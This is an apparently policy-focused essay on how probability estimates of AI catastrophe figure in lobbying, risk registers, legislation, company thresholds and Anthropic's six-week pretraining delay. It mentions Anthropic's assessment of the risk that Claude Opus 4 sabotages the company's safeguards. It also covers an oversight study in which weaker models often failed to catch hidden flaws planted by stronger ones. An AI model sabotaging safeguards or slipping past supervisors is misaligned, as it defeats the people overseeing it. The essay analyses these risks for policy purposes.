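In its campaign statement, ControlAI relies on the same kind of authority. It tells parliamentarians that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies want reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority, and it gives no probability. More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the campaign by December 2025.

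ControlAI has an interest in showing that its method works, since it needs donors and wants others to copy it. García Martínez also met only the politicians who agreed to see her, and had no comparison group that heard the same case with a percentage. Her account is good evidence that a briefer can win over politicians without leading with a number, but it can't show whether she would have won over more of them with one.

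### Reports and registers

Officials have also collected estimates in writing. In 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small company, to report on the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone's staff interviewed more than 200 people and delivered an action plan in early 2024. CNN reported that the staff had asked some employees of AI laboratories for the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably quite biased.

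Those are high figures for a single year. If the risk stayed at 4% a year, it would reach 34% over a decade (1 − 0.96¹⁰), and at 20% a year it would reach 89%. The deadline has passed, and no such effects were apparent by the end of 2024. Someone who had found the two ends of the range equally believable should therefore raise their confidence in the lower one from 50% to about 55% (0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.80)). However, the estimate covered incidents that "could lead to" a disaster, and one might have happened without anyone noticing.

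Gladstone's main proposal, which didn't use the percentages, was for Congress to make it illegal to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. The State Department did not endorse the plan, and Congress didn't adopt the limit. More than two years later, in June 2026, Sanders complained that Congress had not passed "one significant piece of legislation" on the effects of AI, according to the Congressional Record.

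The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious and describes the disagreement over loss of control in words. More than 100 experts contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio, who once put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The January 2025 edition sorted experts into those who find loss of control implausible, those who think it likely, and those who see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so great.

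A minister can learn from this that the experts disagree, but not by how much. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, at 3% and 0.38%, might both fit the "modest" group, although one estimate is about eight times the other. Bengio and his colleagues had good reason to avoid a single figure, since an average would have hidden the disagreement. They could have printed the range, but they would have had to decide whose estimates to include.

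The people who compile national risk registers have to make that choice, because they must give each danger a score. Britain's National Risk Register places emergencies in five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards. Hinton's 10–20% over three decades, if spread evenly, comes to between 1.7% and 3.7% over five years. That would put AI in the middle band, 1–5%, one below the band for a pandemic. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would put it in the bottom band. In 2023 the government avoided the problem by listing AI as a chronic risk, a category for slow-moving dangers that it doesn't score in this way.

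### What sets off a rule

Lawmakers who regulate AI tend to define risk in terms of probability but use other measures to decide when a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can count those calculations, but it has no past catastrophes from which to estimate a probability.

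California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage.

The Frontier Act, the bipartisan bill in the US House, leaves still more to judgement. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". One secretary might apply that phrase to a 1% chance of disaster, and another only to a 50% chance. Writing a percentage into the bill would narrow this discretion, but the company would commission an estimate below the limit and the government one above it. A court would struggle to choose between them, since two teams' estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents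 with flu viruses differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Sanders and Casar's bill avoids the problem because its main provision doesn't depend on a probability estimate. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. A summary of the bill defines superintelligence by its capabilities, such as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance, or being able to overthrow the US government. Someone would still have to decide whether a given system qualifies, and a system might match people at most mental work without being able to overthrow the government.

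AI companies also use capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. The agreement let them define thresholds by estimated risk, but most have used capabilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company can test for that within weeks.

In an August 2026 letter published by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause when its ability to build models outran its safety procedures, Meta's promise to stop development at a "critical risk threshold" that it couldn't mitigate, and OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" in a similar case. He called the companies' conduct a betrayal. An outsider can make that accusation when a company has named the conditions under which it will stop. If a company had instead promised to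 stop at a p(doom) of 5%, it could always avoid stopping by reporting a lower estimate.

In late 2026 the heads of the companies were asking for more rules of this type. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond "successive capability thresholds". On the same day, Amodei proposed that the law block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

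### How low is "very low"?

AI companies publish judgements about how likely a disaster is, mostly in words rather than numbers. In 2025 Anthropic reported on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or safeguards in a way that later led to a catastrophe, and rated that risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic now usually sums up the danger from a model with ratings such as "low" and "very low".

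The rating is about one model, while Hubinger's 10% is about every model anyone builds over ten years. If "very low" means one chance in 1,000 per model, companies release ten such models a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a decade is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. So Hubinger's figure and his employer's rating could both be right. The total would be 63% if "very low" means one in 100, and 1% if it means one in 10,000.

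Anthropic could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing a scale that matches phrases to percentages, as the IPCC does for "very unlikely". It would then have to defend the percentages, and few people at the company could say confidently whether the right number was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The sabotage report explains its rating at length, including what the model failed to do in tests, and readers can check those reasons more easily than a percentage. But most people will see only the rating, and some of them would find "very low" more reassuring than "one in 1,000, for this model".

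### A limit on acceptable risk

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times as high, and the accident he has in mind is far worse. Campaigners often make comparisons like this. But nuclear engineers can estimate how often each pump and valve fails and combine the results, and AI developers can't yet do the same for loss of control.

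*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes a compromise. A company would first decide how much risk was acceptable, then use that limit to choose capability thresholds and rely mainly on those for its decisions. Suppose, to simplify, that society will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that AI helps somebody to carry out a mass poisoning, and that 20 groups a year attempt one. Each group's chance of success with the model's help must then stay below about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The company would look for the capability that pushes a group past that point, perhaps reliable help with the hardest step in making the poison, and would test each new model for it.

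The method lets people argue separately about what society should tolerate and what a model can do. It works best for deliberate misuse, because police and intelligence agencies have some idea of how many people attempt it. For loss of control, there are no attempts to count. Koessler and her colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base decisions on directly, and that regulators, not companies, should eventually set the limits.

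In May 2025 the Guardian reported that Tegmark had called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after hearing that the odds of setting the atmosphere alight were slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark wanted the companies to give a percentage, not just say they felt good about it. His own estimate was about 90%.

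In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, he and three students had tried to show how such a calculation might begin. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, and rated each side's strength with the Elo system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the stronger player should beat the weaker about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, supervision succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game but only about 9% to 14% in the other three, which involved tasks such as spotting hidden flaws in code.

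These are at least measurements that other researchers can repeat. But the result varies by a factor of five depending on the game, and nobody knows which game most resembles controlling a superintelligence. Compton's colleagues, by contrast, could work from known nuclear reactions. No leading AI company appears to have published a figure of the kind Tegmark asked for.

### Anthropic's six weeks

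The clearest recent test of whether companies act on probabilities came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Amodei presented the essay as the second part of his September call to slow down (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage that explains the decision. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It therefore put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy it.

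He gave no probability of catastrophe in that explanation. Anthropic delayed because it had not yet met a standard it had set for itself, and he said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. In Congress, by contrast, the Hugging Face hack did much to produce new bills.

The numbers Amodei did give are about the lead that the delay would reduce. By his account, an American company's lead over its American rivals seldom exceeds a few months, and its lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a 6–12 month lead. He didn't estimate how much safer the extra time would make the model, so a reader can't judge whether it is worth losing that much of the lead, or whether twelve weeks would be better. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he said he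 would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is a weaker commitment than a threshold that outsiders can check, because Anthropic will judge its own progress.

Amodei also rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone with his published p(doom) of 25% can hold that view if they think most of the risk comes from other people's carelessness or from authoritarian governments building it first, but a person who gives the same figure because they think the technology itself is uncontrollable would want to stop now.

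The announcement contained no probability, but news reports still lost some of its meaning. Common Dreams, in its article on Sanders's speech, reported that Anthropic "was halting development of its most advanced AI models" over fears that people could lose control of the technology. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* correctly called it a delay but left out how long it would last.
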